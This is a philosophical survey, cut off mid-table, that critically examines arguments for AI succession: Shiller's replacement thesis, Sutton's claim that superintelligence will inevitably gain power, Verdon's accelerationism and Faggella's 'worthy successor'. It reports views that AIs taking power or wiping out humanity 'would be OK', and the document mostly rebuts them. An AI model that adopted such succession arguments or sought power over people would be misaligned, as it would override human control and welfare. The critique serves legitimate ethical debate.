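Shiller compares his view to the Principle of Procreative Beneficence, which the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. It holds that couples should select, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life. Shiller says the principle seems to imply that we should give up natural reproduction if an artificial child would have a better life than any natural one. He thinks it is morally irrelevant that the artificial child would be made of silicon.

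Savulescu's principle is narrower than that. In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance of the best life* (2009), he and Guy Kahane apply it to couples who have already decided to have a child, so it doesn't determine how many children there should be. The blog post *procreative beneficence* (2011) notes that Savulescu also limits it to couples who use their own biological material. In the post's example, Cathy is about to have a very promising embryo of her own implanted when the clinic offers her a spare one from the world's most fantastic couple. The principle doesn't require her to accept it, and an artificial child is much more like the spare embryo than like one of her own.

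Shiller could reply that this limit is arbitrary if the child's welfare is what matters. That may be true, but many people probably accept the principle only because the limit leaves them free to have their own children.

Savulescu also doesn't think welfare counts equally however we produce it. He and McMahan reject that view because it implies that creating a happy person usually matters more than saving someone's life, since a whole life contains more welfare than the remainder of one. They prefer what they call the Two-Tier View, according to which we have some reason to create better-off people instead of worse-off ones, but a stronger reason to benefit people who will exist anyway.

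### The thesis and its limits

Shiller concludes that once we can design artificial beings who live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer the extinction of the human race and give our resources to these beings. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. In a footnote, he describes a stronger thesis, which he finds about as plausible, that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth because wild animals suffer so much.

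Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He takes no position on whether we're obligated to do it, and allows that we might do nothing wrong by refusing. He doesn't want anyone to commit suicide or to force replacement on people who object, and he wouldn't bar anyone from having natural children. Humans could have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last.

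### One planet, three populations

Shiller's conclusion depends on which theory explains our duties to future generations, but he doesn't say which one does. Suppose the Earth can supply the next generation with 120 billion units of resources. A human uses 12 units and has a welfare of 60, while an artificial being uses 4 and has a welfare of 90. Suppose also that each of the 8 billion people now alive loses 5 units of welfare if no human children follow, and 1 unit if half the usual number do. These numbers are invented, and the true size of the loss to the living is disputed.

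| | All human | Resources split equally | All artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the next generation | 10 billion | 5 billion | 0 |
| Artificial beings | 0 | 15 billion | 30 billion |
| Total welfare | 600 billion | 1,650 billion | 2,700 billion |
| Average welfare | 60 | 82.5 | 90 |
| Loss to people now alive | 0 | 8 billion | 40 billion |

Someone who wants the greatest total welfare should choose replacement, because a gain of 2,100 billion is far larger than a loss of 40 billion. Someone who wants the highest average welfare in the next generation should also choose it. On a person-affecting view, only the loss to people now alive matters, so the all-human world is best on these numbers. One of the other worlds would be better on that view if artificial companions made living people happier overall.

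The Two-Tier View could support any of the three worlds. McMahan and Savulescu don't say how much more the living should count, so suppose a unit of the living's welfare counts *w* times as much as a unit produced by creating someone. The all-artificial world then scores 2,100 − 40*w* relative to the all-human one, and the mixed world scores 1,050 − 8*w*. The all-artificial world scores highest if *w* is below about 33, the mixed world if *w* is between about 33 and 131, and the all-human world if *w* is higher.

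But Shiller points out that the benefits of a utopia would continue in every later generation, while people alive now bear their loss only once. If the same gains recur for a hundred generations, the calculation favors replacement unless *w* is above about 3,300. Any fixed weight will be too small if the future is long enough. To resist him on these grounds, we would need to say that people don't have to give up certain things, however much welfare giving them up would create.

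But the two theories that recommend replacement don't recommend Shiller's utopia. Suppose we could build tiny minds with a welfare of only 3 that each need a tenth of a unit of resources. The Earth could support 1,200 billion of them, with a total welfare of 3,600 billion, so anyone who maximises the total should replace the happy artificial beings as well. Anyone who maximises the average should prefer a single being with a welfare of 95 to 30 billion beings with a welfare of 90 each.

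### Three objections and Shiller's replies

Shiller first considers the objection that imperfections make our lives better, because nothing would be an achievement if everyone were brilliant and healthy and got whatever they wanted. He accepts that good lives need obstacles, but says we could build them into artificial lives, even by making beings who gamble too much or usually fail at love. He also argues that it would be an amazing coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach our children to mismanage money, he points out, so that they will value it more when they have some.

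This seems to defeat the objection, but it raises another problem. Nobody chose to make humans insecure, but if designers made a girl afraid of rejection so that love would mean more to her, she might reasonably resent them for it, even if her life went better as a result.

The next objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller answers that our bodies are hard to repair, genes and environment interact in complicated ways, and AI is advancing faster than psychology. That was a reasonable guess about future technology, but still a guess. He adds that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. This is a better reply, but it depends on how few resources the artificial beings need, and perfected humans might be just as happy. It also wouldn't apply to people who had moved their minds onto computers, if they could survive the process.

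The last objection compares humans to gorillas and blue whales, which we try to preserve even if their lives are less valuable than ours. Shiller replies that artificial beings could differ from each other far more than humans do, that humans have destroyed much natural diversity, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings just to add variety. These replies are persuasive against someone who wants to keep humans for the sake of variety, but they don't answer someone who values humanity because it already exists and she is attached to it, much as you might refuse to trade your grandmother's portrait for a hundred different paintings.

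Shiller also says we could keep "a token number" of humans in small communities. This concession matters more than he suggests, because humanity would then survive rather than be replaced. By the table's figures, keeping a million humans in the artificial world would reduce its total welfare by less than 0.01 percent. Even a slight reason to keep humanity going could outweigh that loss.

### How low a "comparatively low cost" must be

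The Future Beneficence Principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little. If that means little compared with the benefit, the principle hardly protects us. Suppose each living person lost 100 units of welfare instead of 5, and so fell from 60 to −40, a life of misery. The total loss would be 800 billion units, still much less than the 2,100 billion gained.

Shiller seems to mean something gentler, since he says that humanity would have to die out in relative comfort. He doesn't expect the last humans to despair, because they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. That might prevent loneliness, but a woman who has always looked forward to having grandchildren could still lose a great deal. On this reading, his thesis depends on how much people care about a human future, and he says little about that.

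Another difficulty is that Shiller's ban on force makes a mixed world much more likely than an all-artificial one. Suppose 99 percent of people agree to have only artificial children, and the remaining 1 percent, about 80 million people, refuse. If couples in that group and their descendants average three children who grow up to have children, each generation will be 50 percent larger than the last, and after twelve generations there will be more than 10 billion humans. Some descendants would choose artificial children instead, but humanity would die out peacefully only if nearly everyone agreed and kept agreeing.

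A mixed world might also be better than it looks in the table. The table is based on the assumption that every human takes resources from artificial beings, which is plausible if both live on Earth. But artificial beings wouldn't need air or soil, and the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If they lived elsewhere in the solar system, they would lose very little by leaving the whole Earth to humans. Someone who cares only about total welfare would still want them to have the Earth too. Shiller has given everyone else a reason to devote most resources to happier beings, but not the last small share.

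### Utility monsters and superbeneficiaries

Even so, humans might get very little in a mixed world. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to tell us all to sacrifice ourselves to the monster, and Nozick thought this showed the theory was wrong.

Shiller argues for replacing humanity because artificial beings would produce more welfare from the same resources. This is also a reason to give them the resources that living people need, though Shiller doesn't want anyone to be sacrificed. He can consistently say that living people have a right not to be killed or robbed, while people who will never be born have no rights. But if rights can outweigh welfare here, a critic can ask whether living people also have a claim to see their communities continue.

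Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses Derek Parfit's response to Nozick's utility monster. Parfit thought that we can hardly imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life, but can easily imagine millions more lives. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate these two possibilities. The difference matters for Shiller because most of the welfare gain in the table comes from the new beings outnumbering humans, and none of them is a utility monster. Replacing 10 billion humans one for one adds only 300 billion units of welfare, while the 20 billion extra beings add the other 1,800 billion.

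Many people who wouldn't feed a utility monster would save ten lives instead of one. But the ten people in a rescue already exist and will die without help, while the billions of extra beings in Shiller's argument will need nothing from us unless we create them.

Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, asks whether we would have a duty to create superbeneficiaries, beings whose interests exceed ours in quality or quantity. They might feel more intense pleasure than we can, experience more of it per minute, or copy themselves. Conklin thinks utilitarians might well see such a duty, but Kantians probably would not, since Kantian duties concern beings who exist or will exist anyway.

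Conklin argues that other duties would override any duty to replace humanity with happier beings. The argument follows one by Colin Hickey, Travis Rieder and Jake Earl, who think people should have fewer children because climate change threatens humanity. AI hardware uses a lot of energy, wears out quickly and contains rare metals that will eventually run out, whereas a small enough human population could live on renewable resources. A growing population of AIs would therefore speed up a climate disaster, which could destroy both them and us.

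This is a good reason not to create vast numbers of AIs with present technology. But chips are mostly silicon, one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, and cleaner power would remove much of the problem. Shiller also assumes that artificial beings would need fewer resources than humans. If he is right, Conklin's argument is a stronger argument against having human children than against building AIs.

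### Agar on beings who matter more than we do

Each unit of welfare counts the same in Shiller's artificial beings as in humans, so those beings needn't matter more than we do. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012) argues that we shouldn't risk creating post-persons, his term for beings who would matter more than humans.

Many philosophers think that moral status stops rising at personhood. Once someone can reason about what to do and hold others accountable, being better at these things doesn't make her count for more. Agar replies that there could be a higher threshold. A language school might treat all its intermediate students alike, though some know more Spanish than others, and still have an advanced class. He thinks there probably is a higher status because we already know of three levels, with rocks at zero,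 sheep above them and persons above sheep. He argues that we can't say what would qualify a being for it, because anyone who fully understood the necessary kind of reasoning could do it.

The existence of three levels of moral status is not much evidence for a fourth. In *The perils of post-persons*, Sparrow (2012) says that post-persons are easier to imagine than Agar allows. Beings who lived for hundreds of centuries, or had pleasures beyond our imagination, would have interests that we lack, and on some theories those interests alone would give them a higher moral status than ours.

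Agar assumes that post-persons would always treat us as morality requires, but fears that it would require very little of them. Most of us think it wrong to kill people in medical experiments, even to cure a terrible disease, but many accept lethal experiments on monkeys. Agar infers that post-persons could rightly experiment on us, and that they wouldn't owe us the resulting cures, since we don't put monkeys on the waiting list for Parkinson's treatments. He concludes that because nobody has a duty to create such "morally needy" beings, we should avoid the risk.

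The inference is doubtful even if the experiments on monkeys are justified. Agar considers two explanations of why we may not experiment on people. One is that people can reason about what to do, and the other is that no existing being has a higher status. He prefers the second because beings with a higher status may generally use those with a lower one. But he takes all the beings used in his examples, such as carrots and monkeys, to lack this kind of reasoning, so the examples fit the first explanation equally well. If the first explanation is right, we would keep our protection when post-persons arrived.

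Agar also considers the matter only from our side, and *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) objects to this as a bias in favour of ordinary persons. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) imagines a godlike observer who can add people to a world with animals but no people. The people will often have rich lives but will make the animals worse off, and it isn't clear that adding them would be wrong. But the observer is not one of the animals, and we are in the animals' position. If deer could vote on whether to create humans, they would have a good reason to vote no.

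Agar's argument is a problem for people who hope to answer Shiller with a mixed world, because post-persons can sacrifice humans only while humans exist. If the last humans die peacefully without children, almost nobody is exposed to the danger he describes. The danger is greatest where humans and post-persons live together for a long time, and Sparrow thinks it doesn't depend on whether the sacrifices would be justified. People mistreat animals far more than any moral theory allows, and post-persons might do the same to us.

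## Succession as the next step of the universe: Sutton and Verdon

Shiller wants artificial successors because they would be happier than we are. Richard Sutton and Guillaume Verdon start from the history of the universe. Both think the universe is heading towards artificial minds and that people should be glad to help. Sutton argues mainly from how people compete and who ends up with power, while Verdon argues from thermodynamics.

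### Sutton's four steps

Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones bring reward. He gave a keynote called *AI Succession* in Shanghai in July 2023, and in September 2025 he put his case compactly in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
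2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented.

Sutton also places this in a history of the universe with four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Once we understand intelligence, we can build minds deliberately, and those minds can design others. Sutton claimed in a 2025 speech, covered in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized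 control” of AI regulation based on fear*, that part of humans' role in the universe is to create machines that will design new things.

The distinction between replicating and designing is less clear than this suggests. In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the learning rule and sets the reward, but the program learns its own way of getting the reward. Sutton thinks the method works best when people build in as little of their own knowledge as possible. The makers of his superintelligence would therefore understand how it learned but might not understand what it had learned, just as a biologist can understand natural selection without being able to predict which species it will produce.

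### How sure the steps are

Sutton says all four steps seem "clear and sure to happen". If each had a 90 percent chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all four happening would be only about 66 percent.

Sutton is right that humanity has no unified point of view, but people can give up a particular technology without one. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations later joined. That was an easier case because the chemicals had affordable substitutes. A country that gave up superintelligence might give up far more money and power. So Sutton's premise shows that an agreement on superintelligence would be hard to reach, but not that it is impossible.

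A company can also hold back on its own, so competition doesn't make all restraint impossible. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would misuse it. It released larger versions in stages, to allow time to assess the risks, and published the full model in November. But the delay lasted only nine months, two other researchers had released their own version by August, and nobody had decided on humanity's behalf to stop. Sutton's premise still holds if it means only that nobody can make that decision.

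Even if superintelligence is inevitable, it may not come soon. Suppose governments restrict research so tightly that the chance of anyone building a superintelligence is only 5 percent in each decade. The chance that somebody will build one within two centuries is still 64 percent, and somebody almost certainly will eventually. But people would have 200 years on average to learn how to do it well.

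The premise that researchers will figure out intelligence is plausible, because brains show that matter can be intelligent, but Sutton doesn't think they are close. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) calls him an outspoken critic of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He complains that they learn from what people have written and don't keep learning from experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks they represent about a quarter of intelligence. BetaKit reports that he once gave human-like AI a one in four chance of arriving by 2030 and a one in two chance by 2040. In a lecture covered by NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he suggested that superintelligent agents would take several decades. If so, people still have time to influence what those agents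 will be like.

Human-level intelligence probably isn't a natural ceiling. AlphaGo could beat the best human players of the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero could beat AlphaGo every time. But people decided to build AlphaZero, so whether AI development stops at the human level depends on whether people can agree to stop there.

The step about power is the weakest. Among humans, power often goes to people with political office, money or armies rather than to the cleverest. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists on the atomic bomb project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on published terms. These scientists were among the cleverest people alive, but their petition had no effect. Sutton himself remarks that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs.

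Sutton could reply that humans are all roughly equal in intelligence, and that humans and chimpanzees make a better comparison. He also defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and most goals are easier to achieve with more resources. This reply has some merit, but it only shows what a superintelligence could get if it had far-reaching goals and was free to pursue them, and its makers have some influence over both its goals and its freedom.

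The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because Sutton counts augmented humans as successors. If people with better memories and longer lives still raised children and elected governments, he could say that his prediction had come true, and most defenders of humanity would be relieved.

### From "inevitable" to "embrace it"

In *The future of AI*, a February lecture at UCLA, Sutton (2026) argued that we can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, and that if so, we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This argument derives an "ought" from an "is", and it also proves too much. Astronomers expect the last stars to burn out in something like 100 trillion years, which is far more certain than superintelligence, but nobody thinks it calls for pride. Sutton must have some reason to welcome AI other than that it comes next.

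If succession is inevitable, that is at most a reason not to waste effort trying to prevent it. People who accept that they will die still wear seat belts, because they care when and how they die. Sutton likewise told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly and that we should try to make it good. So he thinks some successor is inevitable, and the important question is which one.

He also says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or as alien and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship wouldn't settle the matter, since the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton replied that a lot depends on how people feel about change, and that he is open to it because he thinks humanity's present situation is "pretty bad". Patel said that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar should still have asked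 what kind of change was on offer. He seems right, since dissatisfaction with the present is a reason to consider alternatives but not to accept whichever one comes along.

Sutton also welcomes AI as a way to understand the mind. People have tried to do this for thousands of years, and he thinks that succeeding would be a great achievement for science and the humanities. It would be, but we could understand intelligence without giving power to what we built, just as virologists understand smallpox very well while keeping it contained.

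He also thinks we shouldn't feel entitled to a good place in the future just because we were here first. He asks how much control one species on one planet ought to have, and suggests that people attend to their own goals and families, because those who insist that the whole future go their way will end up fighting. This is a reasonable warning to anyone trying to plan the far future. But a researcher who builds a superintelligence is helping to decide everyone's future, not just attending to her own goals and family, and her decision may be much harder to reverse than a decision to wait.

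Near the end of the interview, Sutton says that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because if people can refuse it, it may not happen. He might mean that each person could decide whether to join in while the world changed around them. But the change could still harm those who declined, just as a farmer who keeps his horses can lose his farm to neighbours with tractors.

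### Whether the less intelligent should accept losing out

According to an essay excerpted on Slashdot, Sutton once asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than them. That sounds as if the less intelligent should accept losing out, but he has also argued for coexistence. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a 2023 session where Sutton suggested treating some AIs, though not self-driving cars, more like citizens than tools. He thought they could live peacefully with people who had different goals, as people do with each other. In the lecture that NUS News covered, he called cooperation the source of all that is good in the world and said that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control.

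His prediction about power undermines this hope. Citizens with different goals can live together largely because none of them can overpower all the others, and because courts and police protect the weak. If AIs gain most of the power, they will control whatever replaces the courts and police, and coexistence will last only as long as they want it to.

At the 2023 session, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that the historical record contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, adding that he wants approaches that avoid dominance. But the first people to settle New Zealand hunted all nine species of moa, a group of large flightless birds, to extinction within a couple of centuries. They weren't hostile to moa and probably never meant to wipe them out. Defenders of humanity have good reason to fear unintended extinction as well as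 deliberate extermination.

Sutton also doesn't need coexistence to last. The Slashdot essayist asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton said that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, and that most species go extinct eventually. He thought it "would be OK" for AIs to wipe us out if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

That "if" makes the claim less extreme than it sounds. But Sutton doesn't say what would make one universe better than another, except that humans are the most interesting part of the universe for now and might not always be. Interest is a poor standard, since a civil war is more interesting than a quiet village but that is no reason to start one. Shiller at least used welfare as his standard and argued that humans got in the way by using too many resources. Sutton would need something similar before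 anyone could tell whether his condition was met.

### Verdon's physics

Verdon has a doctorate in quantum machine learning, worked on quantum computing at Google, and founded the chip company Extropic, according to a transcript of a Lex Fridman interview posted by LZN (2026). Under the name Beff Jezos, he announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in a May 2022 tweet, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In an online discussion transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalls climbing out of a "nihilistic rabbit hole" of thinking that nothing has a point if the universe will end in heat death.

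Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's basic argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Verdon claims that the universe favours matter that captures free energy and turns it into entropy, an idea he draws from his reading of the physicist Jeremy England, who studies how matter behaves when energy flows through it. Verdon thinks that this tendency explains why life replicates and evolves, that intelligence helps living things find more energy, and that consciousness appears when intelligence is great enough. On this view, companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, so capitalism is a form of intelligence. E/acc aims to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up. It has no particular allegiance to biology, and Verdon expects that consciousness will have to move into other materials to reach the stars.

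### What the second law and England's theory cover

Entropy roughly measures how many arrangements of a thing's smallest parts would look the same from outside. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. Suppose 1,000 joules of heat pass from a cup of coffee at 350 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin. The coffee loses about 2.9 units of entropy (1,000 ÷ 350) and the room gains about 3.3 (1,000 ÷ 300), so the total rises. In practice, the law rules out the reverse, in which the room cools and the coffee gets hotter by itself.

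But the second law doesn't set how fast entropy rises. Coffee cools more slowly in a thermos than in a cup, and both obey the law. The law also lets entropy fall in one place as long as it rises by at least as much elsewhere, which is why refrigerators work and children grow. So the second law allows life but doesn't require it, and it gives no advantage to whatever uses up energy fastest.

England's theory says more than this, but only about certain systems. It builds on a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999, which compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

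P(backwards) ÷ P(forwards) = e^(−*S*)

Here *S* is the entropy that the forward process adds to its surroundings, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. If *S* is 10, the process is about 22,000 times less likely to run backwards than forwards. England extended this relation to compare two states that a system might end up in. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a close reading of his paper, identifies four things that make one state more likely than the other: it is nearer to thermal equilibrium, it is easier to move in and out of, reaching it dissipates more energy on average, and the amount dissipated varies less from one path to another.

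Verdon's argument uses only average dissipation, but the other influences can outweigh it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a living state scores 5 points higher than a dead one on average dissipation, 4 points lower on nearness to equilibrium, 3 points lower on ease of access, and the same on the last influence. Its total is 2 points lower, so the dead state is e² (about seven) times as likely.

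England's theory also requires something outside the system to keep driving it, as the Sun drives the Earth. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe drives it, so the theory can't show what the universe as a whole favours.

Even on Earth, life makes little difference to dissipation. If you cut down a tree, the sunlight that fell on its leaves warms the soil instead, and nearly all of it becomes heat either way. Mercury, which has no life, is much smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates about as much solar energy in total. The same reading finds no error in England's derivation. The theory may help explain how life can arise in the right conditions, but we still have to study each planet's chemistry to find out whether it has them.

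### Entropy as a measure of worth

Suppose Verdon were right about the physics, and the universe did favour whatever produces the most entropy. We could then ask whether producing entropy is any sign of worth. A thing that gives off heat sends out entropy at a rate of roughly its power divided by its temperature. (For light the exact figure is about a third higher, which doesn't matter here.)

| | Power (watts) | Temperature (kelvin) | Entropy output (watts per kelvin) | Compared with civilization |
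|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 5,800 | 6.6 × 10²² | about 1 trillion |
| The Earth, from the sunlight it absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 255 | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | about 7,000 |
| Human civilization | 2 × 10¹³ | 300 | 6.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |

On this measure, the Sun is worth a trillion human civilizations. Its brightness varies by about a tenth of a percent over an eleven-year cycle, so the universe gains and loses the equivalent of a billion civilizations each cycle, a change hardly anyone notices. Black holes are an even bigger problem for Verdon's view. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* finds that throwing a mass of nutrients into any realistic black hole produces far more entropy than feeding it to bacteria. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* says you should be extremely sceptical if your mathematics implies that a uniform gas cloud maximises value.

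Counting entropy per kilogram instead would rank a person above the Sun, but it would rank a hair dryer above both. A person gives off about 100 watts and weighs about 70 kilograms, which comes to 1.4 watts per kilogram. The Sun gives off only 0.0002 watts per kilogram, and at a much higher temperature, so a person produces about 140,000 times as much entropy per kilogram as the Sun. A hair dryer produces about 2,000 times as much per kilogram as a person.

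Measuring worth by entropy would also count against efficient engineering. Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed are aiming for a mind that runs on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses. By that measure, the same mind would be a million times more valuable in a data centre that drew 20 megawatts.

### Verdon's best reply

Verdon can reply that he never valued entropy for its own sake. The *Notes* begin with matter that turns free energy into entropy, but they describe the movement's aim as turning free energy into "utility". A defender quoted in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. So perhaps he values consciousness and civilization, and uses the physics to work out how to preserve them. Living things need free energy, and most of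 it lies beyond the Earth. A civilization that stagnates will eventually lose to one that adapts, or run out of energy. If you want minds to exist in the distant future, you should want them to spread into space, in whatever material can survive the journey.

This is a much better argument, and the Sun and the hair dryer are no objection to it. But its moral premise is now that consciousness is good, which thermodynamics does nothing to establish. The argument also gives little support to replacing humanity, because if most free energy is elsewhere, machines can collect it while people stay here.

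Whether the machines would be conscious also matters a great deal. The *Notes* tell readers not to worry about intelligent "zombies" with no inner life, because these would be at a disadvantage competing with conscious minds, but offer no evidence for this. Tractors replaced horses without feeling anything, and if consciousness used energy without improving performance, competition would tend to eliminate it. Similarly, a world without people would have less value, but that doesn't make it unlikely unless those who hold power care about value.

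Verdon also makes an argument that doesn't depend on England. He cites Fisher's theorem, a result in genetics according to which the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. He infers that a civilization should keep as much variety as it can, and let markets find uses for new technologies instead of planning them. Markets often discover things that planners miss. But "fitness" in the theorem means reproductive success, which may have little to do with a good life. Also, when one firm goes bankrupt, the others survive and can learn from its failure, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. The argument is also an odd basis for indifference to biology, since losing every biological mind would greatly reduce variety.

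Some of Verdon's followers apparently give a weaker reply to the charge that they commit the naturalistic fallacy. According to a critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, they say there is no point in fighting the universe because you will lose. If that were true, a movement to help the universe along would be pointless too. If human choices can speed up the process, they can probably slow it down or redirect it, so accelerationists still have to show that speeding it up is a good idea.

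### Lovelock's gentler succession

The British scientist James Lovelock thought that machines could become the planet's leading minds without getting rid of us. He is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicts electronic beings that will design themselves and think up to 10,000 times faster than we do. He thinks the cosmos came to understand itself through us, and he is happy for these beings to continue the work. They might see us much as we see plants, but he expects them to keep us, because overheating would harm them too and living things help to keep the planet cool. This picture is more attractive than Verdon's because it gives the machines a practical reason to protect life. But forests and plankton do most of the cooling, so the machines would have much more reason to protect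 them than to protect people, and would lose that reason if they found an easier way to stay cool.

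## Faggella's worthy successor

Sutton and Verdon tell people to welcome the next stage of the universe, but they say little about what would make one successor better than another. Daniel Faggella puts that question first. He wants humans to build a machine that deserves to replace them, and he thinks many of the machines they could build wouldn't.

Faggella founded the market research firm Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research and has interviewed nearly 1,000 AI leaders, according to *After AGI with Dan Faggella*. He doesn't build AI.

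### What makes a successor worthy

In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, Faggella describes an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He also runs a series of podcast interviews about which minds "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", as he puts it in the sixth interview, *Joscha Bach*.

This definition sets a low standard, since a cruel person might gladly hand the future to a cruel machine. Faggella therefore also requires that the successor be conscious and that it keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He calls the second trait autopoiesis, a word biologists use for the way a living cell continually makes its own parts.

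Faggella calls what grows in this process "potentia". He borrows the word from the philosopher Spinoza and uses it for all the powers by which living things keep themselves going. Eyes, immune systems and mathematics all add to it. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes it to mean roughly "the spark of life", though he admits this is a guess, and says Faggella thinks we have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to hold such views but now rejects them.

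Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to one torch that carries it. In this comparison, a torch matters because it carries the flame. He also compares us to horseshoe crabs, which have existed for more than 400 million years. If evolution had stopped with them, there would be no music or friendship, and no crab could have known what was missing. Faggella thinks that greater minds may likewise reach "higher goods" that we can't imagine. De Garis made a similar point using bacteria, though Faggella is sometimes blunter. In a tweet that Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he says that "dumb apes forever" would be a "dumbass ending for earth life".

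Verdon wants everyone to build as fast as possible, but Faggella considers the present race towards human-level AI reckless, because a company hurrying to beat its rivals is unlikely to make a worthy successor. He wants researchers and governments to discuss openly what they are trying to create, and to coordinate so that competition doesn't determine what they build. But he opposes keeping AI as humanity's tool forever. A Terran and Faggella could therefore support the same treaty to slow AI down this decade, but they would disagree about whether it should last, because Faggella would hope for it to end with a worthy successor.

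### The New York symposium

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox, on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. She says people came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress and one of the speakers, rejected the premise and said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. In his own talk, Faggella said they could either tie their moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes" forever or ask "the cosmic questions". The audience applauded loudly.

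Afterwards, a couple of dozen people had drinks on a hotel balcony and turned out to want different things. A biologist hoped to merge humans with AI, then let the AI direct its own evolution and ours. He accepted that only a select group of humans would survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be okay if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on. But that would preserve little more than a record of human culture.

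The biologist supports Torres's complaint about the word "successionism", since he wanted transformed humans, and not AIs alone, to inherit the Earth.

Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Her report shows that influential people came to hear Faggella, but Carson came too, so attendance doesn't imply agreement. Some guests are anonymous, so readers can't ask them what they meant, and what they said over cocktails doesn't commit their employers to anything. She also mentions Marc Andreessen, who listed effective accelerationists among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who invested in Verdon's company. These are evidence of support for Verdon's movement, but Faggella doesn't share its enthusiasm for speed.

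### Whether the successor would be conscious

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom writes that if competition eliminated consciousness, the result could be a civilization richer and more intricate than any before it, in which nobody feels anything. He calls it "a Disneyland without children". Faggella would agree that such a civilization had let the flame go out, which is why he requires the successor to be conscious, but somebody would have to check that it was.

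Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, distinguishes two meanings of "consciousness". Functional consciousness is the processing that lets a system use information to reason, report and decide. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience feels like, such as the redness of red. Engineers can test for functional consciousness by observing what a machine does. Phenomenal consciousness raises what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of explaining why any of this processing comes with feeling instead of happening "in the dark".

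Many philosophers are functionalists, who define a mental state by the role it plays. On this view, a computer could be in pain if something in it played the role of pain. Ned Block tried to show that functionalism is incomplete. In one version of his thought experiment, a hundred billion people each act as one neuron and pass signals by radio, together copying the organisation of a brain. Functionalists seem to have to say that the crowd as a whole can have a headache. Most people find that absurd, though it is also hard to see how the mass of cells in a brain can have a headache, and we know that it can.

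The main scientific theories disagree about machines for similar reasons. The table gives the usual reading of each.

| Theory | What makes a state conscious | A machine on ordinary chips |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | The system makes the information available to all its parts | Could be conscious, with the right design |
| Higher-order thought | The system represents its own mental state | Could be conscious, with the right design |
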